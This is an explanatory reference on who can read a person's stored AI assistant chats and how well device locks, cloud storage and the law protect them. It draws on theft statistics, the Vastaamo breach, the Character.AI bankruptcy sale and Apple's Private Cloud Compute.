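A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, and trying them all takes 800 seconds. A six-character passcode in which each character can be a lowercase letter or a digit has 36⁶ possibilities, or about 2.18 billion. On average, an attacker finds a randomly chosen passcode after trying about half the possibilities.

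| Passcode | Possibilities | Time to try them all | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| Eight digits | 100 million | 93 days | 46 days |
| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2.18 billion | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Ten digits | 10 billion | 25 years | 13 years |

These times apply only to an attacker who has found a way around the phone's other defense, the waits it imposes after wrong guesses. An iPhone imposes no wait after the first three wrong passcodes. After the fourth through ninth, it imposes waits of one minute, five minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, three hours and eight hours, which total 12 hours and 21 minutes before the tenth guess. Restarting the phone during a wait starts that wait again. If the tenth guess is also wrong, the phone disables itself until someone connects it to a computer.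 Users can also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong passcodes.

With ten guesses, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit passcode and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit one. The thief's odds are much better if the owner used a child's birthday.

Android slows each passcode guess by only about 25 milliseconds and relies mainly on its security hardware to limit guesses. Google tightened these limits in 2026. Someone who spends 15 minutes with a Pixel phone now gets 7 guesses instead of 36, according to 9to5Google.

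A Mac that has just started allows ten password attempts at the login window, with similar waits. Its recovery tools allow more attempts, but if those run out too, the data on the drive becomes permanently unreadable. Apple doesn't enforce these limits after the user has logged in, because malware could otherwise destroy the user's files by entering wrong passwords.

### Phone theft and stolen passcodes

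Phone theft is common, though it has been falling in London. Police there recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). From January to August 2026 they recorded 39,793, about a fifth fewer than in the same months of 2025.

The Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *Anuário Brasileiro de Segurança Pública* (2026) records 830,890 phones stolen in Brazil in 2025, or 95 an hour. The city of São Paulo has 5.6% of Brazil's people and a fifth of the country's phone thefts and robberies.

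There is no comparable police figure for the whole of England and Wales because the published data do not separate phones from other stolen property, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that recorded thefts from the person, a category that includes many phones, fell by 20% to 115,891 in the year to June 2026.

None of these figures measure how often a thief got past the lock screen. Many stolen phones go to buyers who want the handset or its parts. The chats on those phones are probably safe if the phones were locked.

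The danger is greater when the thief knows the passcode. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal described thieves who watched, and sometimes filmed, people typing their passcodes and then stole their phones. Tom's Guide's *This nasty iPhone passcode scam could cost you thousands of dollars* lists cases in New York, Austin, Denver, Boston, Minneapolis and London, mostly involving people on nights out.

TechSpot's *Criminals are spying on iPhone users' passcodes and stealing their handsets* reports that one victim lost more than $10,000 from bank accounts. Some thieves looked through victims' photos, found the last digits of their Social Security numbers, and used them to open credit cards. The reports don't mention AI assistants, but a thief searching photos for an identity number could just as easily search chats, and might find something to use for blackmail.

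The Metropolitan Police say early data indicate that criminals increasingly contact victims after a theft, posing as a trusted organization, to get passwords and account details that can unlock the phone. Some use threats. A thief who gets the passcode this way doesn't have to guess it, so the 80 milliseconds and the 12 hours of waiting don't protect the phone.

### What theft protections cover inside an assistant app

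Apple created Stolen Device Protection in response to the passcode thefts. It became the default for all iPhone users with iOS 26.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). Away from familiar places such as home and work, the phone requires the owner's face or fingerprint instead of the passcode for certain actions, including using saved passwords. Some changes, such as setting a new Apple Account password, also require a one-hour wait and a second face or fingerprint check, according to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*.

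The list does not include opening an ordinary app, so a thief who knows Joanna's passcode can still unlock her phone, open the assistant and read a year of chats, unless she has locked that app or it has its own lock.

An iPhone user can lock an app by holding a finger on its icon and choosing to require Face ID or Touch ID. This alone does little to stop someone who knows the passcode, because the phone accepts the passcode instead. Apple's *Use locked apps with Stolen Device Protection* explains that app locking and Stolen Device Protection are stronger together. The table shows what someone who knows the phone's passcode needs to open the assistant.

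| Settings on the iPhone | Away from familiar places | At home or work |
|---|---|---|
| App not locked | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| App locked, Stolen Device Protection off | Passcode | Passcode |
| App locked, Stolen Device Protection on | Owner's face or fingerprint | Passcode |
| The same, with protection set to "Always" | Owner's face or fingerprint | Owner's face or fingerprint |

The default setting is designed for street thieves, who are rarely in the victim's home, but a former partner collecting his son may well be there. Joanna would need the "Always" setting to keep him out, and even then he could get in if his face or fingerprint were still registered on her phone from when they lived together.

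Locking the app also keeps its contents out of notification previews and search, according to Apple's *Lock or hide apps on your iPhone*. But the lock applies only to the app on that device, so it would not stop someone from opening the same chats on Joanna's laptop, or on the assistant's website if her phone's browser is signed in.

Android's equivalent, Identity Check, also requires a face or fingerprint outside trusted places. Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* that it now covers every app that uses Android's standard screen for checking faces or fingerprints. Banking apps usually have such a check, but Identity Check adds no protection to an assistant app that opens without one.

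Another Android feature, Theft Detection Lock, uses the phone's motion sensors to detect when someone snatches it and runs, and then locks the screen. This helps when the phone is already unlocked in the owner's hand, since a passcode gives no protection then. It would not help if a thief quietly picked the phone up from a table. Google has turned the feature on by default for new phones in Brazil.

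### What police extraction tools can reach

Police use tools from companies such as Cellebrite to copy data from phones. If the phone is unlocked or officers have the passcode, these tools can usually copy most of what is stored on it. This can include the assistant's chat files, database journals and logs that may hold deleted messages, and login tokens for online accounts.

If a locked phone has been unlocked since it last started, a data-extraction tool must exploit a flaw in the phone to read files whose keys are still in memory. These files normally include an assistant's chats. If the phone has not been unlocked since it started, the same tool may get little more than system data unless it can also guess the passcode.

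In 2018 the cryptographer Matthew Green estimated how long GrayKey, a tool sold to police, would need to open an iPhone, assuming that it avoided Apple's enforced delays between guesses. He estimated at most 22.2 hours for a six-digit passcode, according to AppleInsider's *Researcher estimates GrayKey can unlock 6-digit iPhone passcode in 11 hours*, which works out to 80 milliseconds a guess. At that rate, a random ten-digit passcode would have taken up to 25 years.

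That estimate is a poor guide to current phones, because manufacturers fix flaws and toolmakers look for new ones. A tool that opens one model may fail on the next or stop working after an update. Toolmakers also keep most details of their tools' capabilities confidential. A long passcode still helps if the phone's enforced waits between guesses fail.

Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without being unlocked, and Google added a similar feature to Android in 2025. A phone that police hold over a long weekend may therefore return to the state in which its files are hardest to reach.

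An extraction can also expose people who are not suspected of a crime. If a witness gave police her phone so that they could copy some threatening messages, a full copy would also include her chats about depression.

### Partners who look

Partners can get into a phone much more easily than thieves or police. They are often near it while its owner sleeps, and many know the passcode. In October 2019, Pew Research Center surveyed 4,860 US adults. Among those in a relationship, three quarters had given their partner their phone's password, and 34% said they had looked through their current partner's phone without that person's knowledge (42% of women and 25% of men).

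People may not admit in a survey that they have looked through someone else's phone without permission. For *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (2016), Marques, Muslukhov and colleagues used a method that kept each participant's answer secret. They randomly divided people into two groups, gave each group a list of statements and asked only how many were true. One group's list had an extra statement, about having looked through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people for whom the extra statement was true. For example, if the group with the shorter list averaged 2.00 and the other averaged 2.31, the share would be 31%.

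That was the researchers' estimate for their online participants; adjusted to match the US population, it came to about one adult in five. The estimate covers the phones of friends, relatives and colleagues as well as partners, so it can't be compared directly with Pew's figure.

People who look through someone else's device probably do so mostly out of curiosity or jealousy, but some do it as part of abuse. For *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke with 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who help them, in New York City. They found that abusers mostly relied on ordinary features of phones and accounts, which took little technical skill. Some owned the victim's device or paid for the phone plan. Others knew the password, guessed the answers to security questions or forced the victim to reveal them. The study describes how abusers carry out this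 surveillance but doesn't measure how common it is.

The ONS estimates that 7.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced partner abuse in the year to March 2026. This figure covers many kinds of abuse, only some of which involve a phone. The figure was 6.1% a year earlier, but changes to the questionnaire probably account for part of the rise.

All three studies of people looking at or controlling someone else's phone predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how often partners read conversations with an AI assistant. Those conversations may reveal more about someone's state of mind than their text messages do.

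Disk encryption doesn't protect Joanna's conversations from her former partner, because he knows her six-digit passcode. When he enters it, the phone produces the same decryption keys as it does for her. The phone's delays after wrong guesses don't stop him because he doesn't need to guess.

A few minutes with her phone can also give him lasting access. If he signs in to her assistant account on his own tablet, confirming the login with a code sent to her phone, her new chats may appear on the tablet for months. Changing the phone's passcode afterwards would not end that session. She would have to find the tablet in the account's list of devices, if the assistant has one, and sign it out.

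For someone who still lives with an abuser, blocking the abuser's access to their phone can be dangerous. A partner who is used to checking the phone will notice a new passcode or a locked app and may demand an explanation. Security advice written for theft doesn't cover this risk. It may be safer to plan the change with a domestic-abuse service first, from a device the partner never uses.

### Parents and housemates

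Parents often set up a teenager's phone and may insist on knowing the passcode. Some have good reason to worry, and a parent who finds a chat about suicide might save their child's life. But teenagers who expect a parent to read their chats may stop writing honestly or move to a service the parent doesn't know about.

The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 don't show parents what their teenager writes, but can alert them in rare cases when the company detects signs of serious danger. A parent who knows the passcode to the teenager's phone can still pick it up and read the conversations.

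Housemates usually have less reason and less opportunity to look, but a shared computer can expose the chats by accident. If everyone uses one account on the family laptop, a daughter who opens the browser to do homework may find her mother's assistant already signed in. Separate user accounts would prevent most of this, provided the passwords are not written down where others can see them.

### Employers who manage a device

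An employer can control a device without touching it. Companies use management software to set rules for work phones and laptops, install programs and reset devices. According to Apple's documentation, an organization can keep recovery keys for its employees' Macs. If Joanna's firm has the key for her work laptop, it can unlock the drive without her password.

An employer's power to reset a forgotten passcode on Android depends on how it manages the phone. According to the Android Open Source Project, companies can create reset tokens only for fully managed phones and work profiles. A work profile is a separate area for the company's apps on an employee's own phone, with its own encryption keys. A reset token for the work profile therefore wouldn't open an assistant that the employee installed on the personal side. A fully managed phone doesn't have this separation.

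These keys and tokens exist mainly so that a company can recover its files when someone forgets a password or leaves. Their existence isn't evidence that employers read private chats. But an employee who wants to hide a depressive episode from her manager would do better to keep such conversations off the company's devices and accounts.

### Buyers of used devices

A properly erased phone is safe to sell. The phone can destroy its encryption keys instead of overwriting every file, which takes seconds and makes the remaining data permanently unreadable. Apple advises owners to turn off Stolen Device Protection before they sell.

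Most of the risk comes from devices that nobody erased. People trade in a phone without erasing it because the screen is broken and they can't reach the settings, or they give an old laptop to a cousin after deleting only a few folders. The new owner of the laptop may find the browser still signed in to the assistant and, if the laptop isn't encrypted, may be able to recover the deleted folders.

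Someone who carefully erases a laptop may forget about the external drive used for its backups and give it away. Unless the backup is encrypted, anyone who gets the drive can plug it into another computer and look for the chats, because no chip or passcode protects them.

### Relatives after a death

When a phone's owner dies, the encryption that keeps thieves out also keeps out relatives who don't know the passcode. Apple cannot remove the passcode without erasing the device, so chats stored only on the phone may be lost for good. Chats in an online account may survive, but relatives still need a way into the account.

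Some people want their families to have access to their data after they die. Apple lets users name a Legacy Contact, who can then request their iCloud data with an access key and a death certificate. That data may include device backups, which may contain chats from some apps. Google's Inactive Account Manager can share selected data with chosen people after an account has been unused for some months. Both require users to plan ahead, and some may never have thought about who will inherit their conversations with an assistant.

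These records can be valuable to families. In a case NPR reported, Sophie Rottenberg's parents might never have learned how long she had been struggling or what she had tried if they had not had her laptop. The chats on it answered some of their questions, though not all.

A record can also serve as evidence. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his father looked through Adam's phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, The New York Times reported. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The family could not have brought the case in this form if they had been unable to read the conversations.

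The same record can hurt the people who read it. It may contain a secret about a sibling, or anger at a parent that was written on one bad evening and never meant for the parent to see. Relatives may also search it for signs they should have noticed, and blame themselves for missing something the person carefully hid.

The dead person's wishes deserve weight, but they are often impossible to know. Someone who hid their depression to spare their family worry might have wanted them to understand it afterwards, or might have been horrified at the idea of them reading the conversations. An assistant could ask users, at a calm moment, whether anyone should receive their conversations after they die. It could let them choose to share everything, selected chats or nothing, so that they could leave an explanation without sharing every private conversation.

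## How cloud storage compares

A thief or former partner has to get hold of a user's device or infect it to read the chats stored there. If a company keeps the chats on its servers, someone can expose them without access to the device, and can expose every other user's chats at the same time. The company's staff, its future owners and the courts may also be able to read the chats, unless the company has built its service so that it can't read what it stores.

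### The Vastaamo breach

The clearest example of a mass breach involves therapists' notes, not chats. In November 2018 a hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, broke into the systems of Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy provider in Finland, and copied a database of about 33,000 clients. According to The Record, the breach became public only in 2020, when he tried to extort the company and then thousands of patients directly. When many refused to pay, he published therapy notes.

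A district court convicted Kivimäki in 2024 of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail and more than 9,200 counts of spreading private information, Newsday reported. If each count represents one client, he tried to blackmail nearly two thirds of the clients and exposed more than a quarter. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, which AP called a record number. A lawyer for some 1,500 clients told a Finnish newspaper that at least a few victims had died by suicide because of the breach. This is one lawyer's account, and the cause of a suicide is hard to establish, but the claim is plausible.

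An appeal court raised Kivimäki's sentence by eight months to six years and 11 months, according to ThreatCluster's *Vastaamo Hacker Kivimäki Appeals Six-Year Sentence for Data Breach and Extortion*. Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in July 2026, as Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported, more than seven and a half years after the theft. The appeal court had released him from detention in September 2025, so the authorities had to start looking for him to make him serve the rest of his sentence.

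Prosecutors also charged Vastaamo's former chief executive, Ville Tapio. A court gave him a three-month suspended sentence for failing to pseudonymize and encrypt patient data as EU data protection law requires, according to Dissent's *Fi: Hacked therapy centre’s ex-CEO gets 3-month suspended sentence* (2023). An appeal court later cleared him. According to CyberMaterial, the court found that the evidence did not support a criminal charge against him personally for the company's technical shortcomings.

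Vastaamo was far smaller than the companies behind the main AI assistants, which can afford much better security, so its breach is weak evidence of how likely theirs are. It is better evidence of what happens after a breach. Patients did not know for about two years that someone had copied their records. A client who asked Vastaamo to delete her notes in 2019 would already have been too late. The case also shows that one person can blackmail thousands of people at once when a single database holds their secrets and contact details.

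### What a company can do with text it can read

OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning by analyzing real conversations. This kind of analysis is useful because a company that never looks at conversations about suicide can't easily tell whether its assistant handles them well. But users who thought their conversations were private may have had them examined later.

Companies often try to reduce this risk by separating the text from the account. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice from February 2026 that predates the new version of Siri, describes one method. Apple stores transcripts of requests under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's Apple Account. It may use the transcripts for up to two years to improve Siri and related products, including by fine-tuning models. It may also review a small subset and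 keep it longer. Apple stores audio recordings only if the user opts in, and according to *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, only Apple employees can then access them.

Removing the account number works well for a request to set a timer. It would work less well for messages to a chatbot about the user's life, because the text itself can identify the writer. For example, if a user writes one long message about her bookkeeping job at a building firm, her manager Colin, and her son's school, a reviewer who lives nearby might recognize her.

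A company can also use chats it can read to choose advertisements. Apple says it does not use Siri transcripts to build a marketing profile and never sells them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its assistant to personalize ads, but not those on sensitive topics such as health. Its software has to identify conversations about health to exclude them, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

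Courts and police can also demand chats from the company, which can hand over a readable history without the user's phone or passcode. She may not learn of the demand until later, if at all. If the chats were stored only on her laptop, courts or police would normally have to seize it or order her to produce them.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company's promises about chats last only until it closes or is sold. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, stores every exchange on its servers. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and asked a Delaware court to let it sell all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

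Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data Character.AI could sell and on what terms. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

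In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware one day earlier. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. The contract made the deal conditional on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user consent and age checks lapsed at closing, and that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after closing.

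On November 23, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., filed an objection to a plan to auction Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) presents their case. The planned auction covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and the data included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

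The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. They also quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, which had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They asked the court to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and attach conditions to any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won again at the December 1 auction, with a much higher bid and one important change. The table compares its November contract with what Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

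| Term | November contract | Terms announced on December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | More than $32 million in cash and other consideration |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer |
| Minors' accounts and chats | Part of the sale | Left out |
| Buyer's privacy duties afterwards | None in the contract | A general commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" |

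The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31.

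Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and the chats are moving so that users can still open them. That is a fair point, since some people have talked to the same character for years and would lose something they value if everything were erased at bankruptcy. But the seller's stated purpose does not bind the next owner unless the court writes it into its order. A safer approach would be to ask each adult whether their chats should move, and to delete the chats of those who don't answer after several reminders.

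Excluding minors' accounts from the sale only partly addresses the attorneys general's most serious complaint. Some children give a false age when they sign up, so their accounts may be counted as adults', and others have turned 18 since writing their chats. The states' filing specifically objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors, a wider category than the accounts of people now under 18. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) notes that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025. A year later, minors' accounts and chat histories were still part of the proposed sale.

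If Character.AI had kept all its chats on users' phones, the buyer would have received none of them at closing. But it would still have taken over the app and could have sent out an update that uploaded the saved chats, much as an update to Urban VPN Proxy began collecting conversations from people who had installed it for another purpose. Local storage therefore protects users from a new owner only as long as the app does not upload their chats.

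### What the cloud does better

People who keep these conversations on a laptop have to install updates, spot fake installers and choose a decent password themselves. A large cloud company employs people to watch its servers around the clock, and it can fix a flaw there for every user in one night. It can also block a login from a country where the user has never been, a protection that a folder on a laptop lacks.

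These advantages depend on the company. A small start-up that keeps its users' chats on a rented server may be no more careful than Vastaamo was, and its app can look as professional as a big company's.

Cloud storage also protects people from losing the record. If Joanna drops her phone in a river, she loses any chats stored only on it, including anything she wanted to show her doctor. But the easier it is for a company to restore someone's data, the more of that data the company can usually read. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* describes this trade-off. By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to most of what people store in iCloud, its online storage service, so it can help someone who has forgotten a password. It can't do this for end-to-end encrypted data, so a user who loses access to that data needs a device passcode, a recovery key or a trusted contact to get it back.

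If a phone goes missing, the user can often sign it out of the assistant from another device. In the companion-app tests, deleting data on the server sometimes worked better than deleting it on the phone. Signing out after each use also helps keep conversations private from others in the same house.

### How much risk a second copy adds

A simple calculation helps in comparing these arrangements. Call the yearly chance of a server breach that exposes Joanna's chats p, and the yearly chance that someone gets them from her device q. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − p)(1 − q). If she keeps a readable copy in both places, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is therefore:

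chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Nobody knows the real values of p and q, which differ greatly between companies and between people. If p is 1% and q is 3%, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or 3.97%. The table also gives the chance over five years, assuming the risk stays the same each year and the years are independent.

| Where a readable copy exists | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
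| Server only | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Device only | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Both | 4.0% | 18.3% |

The server's large advantage in these numbers is overstated, because the first row leaves out attackers who get into the account through the device. Most phones and laptops stay signed in. If half of all device compromises also give the attacker a working login, the yearly risk for server-only storage rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or about 2.5%.

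The two events may not be independent either, since Joanna might use the same password for her laptop and her account. However they are connected, the chance of at least one exposure must be between 3%, the larger of the two risks, and 4%, their sum. Encrypting the server copy end to end matters more, because a thief who breached the server would then get only scrambled text. The risk from keeping both copies would fall to about 3%, the same as for the device alone.

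The formula counts any exposure as one event, however many people it affects. Imagine two services with 100,000 users each. One keeps chats only on users' devices, and each user has a separate 1% chance of exposure each year. The other keeps all chats on one server, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes everyone. Both services expose an average of 1,000 people a year.

The first service has between 900 and 1,100 victims in nearly every year. The second has none in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a single breach affects 100,000 people. Until that breach, its users would probably consider it perfectly safe, and its managers might too.

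Joanna's chance of exposure is 1% either way, but the consequences differ. A mass breach makes it worth a criminal's time to automate blackmail, and if the records appear online, any employer can look up a name. But a mass breach also tends to become public, so victims learn what happened and can support one another, whereas someone exposed alone may never find out. Whoever reads that person's records is also more likely to know her, and a former partner who wants custody can do more damage with one page than a stranger abroad can with 100,000. So although a regulator has good reason to worry most about the server, a woman whose former partner knows her passcode has good reason to worry about her phone.

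### Cloud models that keep nothing

A cloud model needs readable text to produce an answer, so encrypting the saved copy does not protect the text while the model processes it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to protect text during that step, for requests that are too demanding for a model on the device. The phone encrypts the request and sends it only to servers running software that Apple has approved and published. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer, without keeping the request or the answer.

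Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the request only to answer it, and then discards it |
| Enforceable guarantees | The protection comes from the technology itself, so it doesn't rest on staff following a policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's engineers have no special way in, even to repair a fault |
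| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one person's requests without compromising the system broadly |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the published software |

Apple may still record the approximate size of each request and answer, the feature used and the time taken, but says it can't link these details to an account. Users can switch on a log of the requests their device has sent and export it as a file. The log helps them check Apple's claims, but it gives anyone worried about a partner another record to protect.

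In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it keeps complete control of the software and maintains a public-style ledger of the hardware, to which it can add entries but can't secretly remove them. For parts that could leak users' data if tampered with, it relies on checks from at least two independent suppliers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), which gives Google's side, describes the arrangement as a platform the two companies built together. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer test period, so the earliest testers did not have all of them.

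Private Cloud Compute offers stronger evidence that data stays private than a privacy policy does, because researchers can inspect the software and earn rewards for finding flaws. Users still have to trust that researchers do look, and that nobody else finds a weakness in the chips first. The protection also doesn't cover data that leaves the system. A question about current events may go to a web search, and if a user sends a question to another company's chatbot through Siri, that company's terms apply.

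Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp earlier that year. Both run cloud models in isolated hardware that the companies say they can't see into. At launch, neither system ran the company's main chatbot, so people using that chatbot did not automatically get this protection. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to add encryption on the user's own device for ChatGPT messages.

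### The new Siri app and its saved conversations

When Apple presented its new version of Siri in June 2026, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). That may be true of the servers that run the model, but the Siri app has to store conversations because its purpose is to let people return to them.

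Apple says the app uses iCloud "to privately sync" the history across a user's devices. "Privately" could mean end-to-end encryption, but Apple's documents don't confirm this. As of July 2026, before the app's general release, the *iCloud data security overview* listed 15 kinds of data that are end-to-end encrypted by default, including health data, journal entries and "Siri information". A note defined "Siri information" as settings, personalization and a small sample of requests, and didn't mention whole conversations. Apple may encrypt those end to end too, but someone who needs to be certain can't rely on that list.

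Users can protect more of their data by turning on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that raises the number of end-to-end encrypted data categories to 25. The most useful addition is the device backup. By default, Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups, which can expose data that is otherwise end-to-end encrypted. For example, Messages encrypts synced texts end to end, but if iCloud Backup is also on, the backup includes a copy of the key. Advanced Data Protection encrypts the backup itself end to end, including that key. It also covers other companies' app data in the backup, so it could protect chats from an assistant that Apple didn't make. Apple can still read some details, such as the date and size of each backup and the list of apps in it, which could show that someone uses a companion app.

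The Siri app also lets users limit how long it keeps conversations. The Next Web's *Apple's Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats*, published before the launch, described automatic deletion as the default and as an advantage over rivals that make temporary chats optional. But the test version kept conversations forever unless the user chose 30 days or one year in the settings, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*.

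A 30-day limit would reduce the harm from almost every threat to the record. If Joanna had used such an app with this limit, her message from the night of May 9 would have disappeared from her history by about June 8, and anyone who got in later would find only the most recent month of chats. She would also lose any older chats she wanted to keep, and an assistant that relies on its history would have less information about her. Many people would be better off with a setting that deletes ordinary chats after a month but lets them save a few.

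Besides its own chats, the Siri app has access to a user's messages, emails and photos, which it can search to answer a question. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that each new ability adds to what Apple's privacy design has to protect.

### Threats to each storage arrangement

The table compares the four arrangements from the start of this reference. It assumes that the device is signed in and that any history stored without end-to-end encryption is readable. "Recent messages" means whatever the company's servers keep after answering. This can range from nothing, with a system like Private Cloud Compute, to months of text.

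| Threat | Model and history on the device | Cloud model, history on the device | Ordinary cloud account | Cloud model, encrypted sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the company's servers | No chats there to steal | Recent messages | Whole history, for every user | Recent messages; synced copy unreadable |
| Staff review, training or ads | No chats to use | Recent messages | Whole history, within the company's policy | Recent messages |
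| Legal demand to the company | No chats to hand over | Recent messages | Whole history | Recent messages; synced copy unreadable |
| Sale of the business | No chats to transfer, but updates may change the app | Recent messages, and updates may change the app | History may go to the buyer | Synced copy unreadable, but updates may change the app |
| Infostealer on the computer | Whole history, perhaps with deleted chats | Whole history, perhaps with deleted chats | A stolen token may open the history until the user signs out everywhere | Local copy, and perhaps the keys |
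| Thief with a locked phone | Depends on the passcode and the phone's state | Depends on the passcode and the phone's state | Same, but the user can sign out remotely | Same; signing out may not erase the local copy |
| Partner who knows the passcode | Can read everything | Can read everything | Can read everything unless the user signs out | Can read everything |
| Lost or broken device | History lost without a backup | History lost without a backup | History survives | History survives if the user still has a key |
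| Incomplete deletion | Traces in files, logs and backups | Traces on the device, and perhaps on servers | Traces on servers, which the user can't check | Traces on the device; server copy unreadable |

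## What the law protects

Most privacy laws regulate organizations that hold other people's information. If Joanna runs a local model and keeps her chats in a folder on her own laptop, there may be no such organization for them to regulate. The rules that let police, border officers and opponents in a lawsuit demand evidence apply to whoever has the record, which is Joanna if the only copy is on her laptop.

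### HIPAA and the FTC's breach rule

HIPAA binds health plans, most health care providers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. An ordinary AI assistant is none of these, wherever it keeps its chats. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) states in its opening findings that HIPAA does not protect the health data that certain apps and websites collect.

If a clinic gives its patients a chatbot, HIPAA can apply to the copies that the clinic and its contractors hold, but not to copies that patients save on their own phones, because patients have no duties under HIPAA. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that HIPAA also permits disclosure under court orders and some subpoenas.

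The Health Breach Notification Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, applies to health apps outside HIPAA. Adopted in 2009 and widened in 2024, it requires the company behind a "personal health record" to tell users when someone acquires their unsecured health information without their authorization. Properly encrypted information does not count as unsecured. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* gives the example of an app that lets people enter their mental state and can sync with a sleep monitor. The app counts as a personal health record even if the user never connects a monitor.

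General assistants are harder to classify. The FTC wrote in 2024 that a product must be more than tangentially related to health to be covered. ChatGPT's health feature, which draws on connected health accounts, comes much closer to meeting that standard than an assistant people use mainly for email.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applies the duty to give notice of a breach to a record "maintained or offered by" the company. A company that sells a mood app arguably offers the record inside it, even if the data stay on the phone. But the duty begins when the company discovers a breach, and a company that receives nothing from Joanna's laptop would not normally learn that an infostealer had copied her chats. The FTC's examples from 2009 include a stolen laptop, but in the case it works through, a company's employee loses the laptop. If a thief took Joanna's own laptop, she would already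 know about the theft without a notice.

The rule is more useful against an app that breaks its promises. Since 2024, its definition of a breach has included unauthorized disclosures by the company itself. If a covered app claimed to keep chats on the phone but sent them to an advertiser without permission, the company would have to tell its users.

### State laws on health data and chatbots

Washington's Act protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health. It also covers health information that a company derives from other data with machine learning, so it would cover a depression score based on when someone opens an app. A company may collect such data only with the user's consent or to the extent needed to provide what the user asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Users can have their data deleted, including from backups,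 and can sue under the state's consumer-protection law.

The Act generally applies to any business that operates in Washington or provides products there and handles this kind of data, according to the *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, so it covers a developer in Texas with customers in Seattle.

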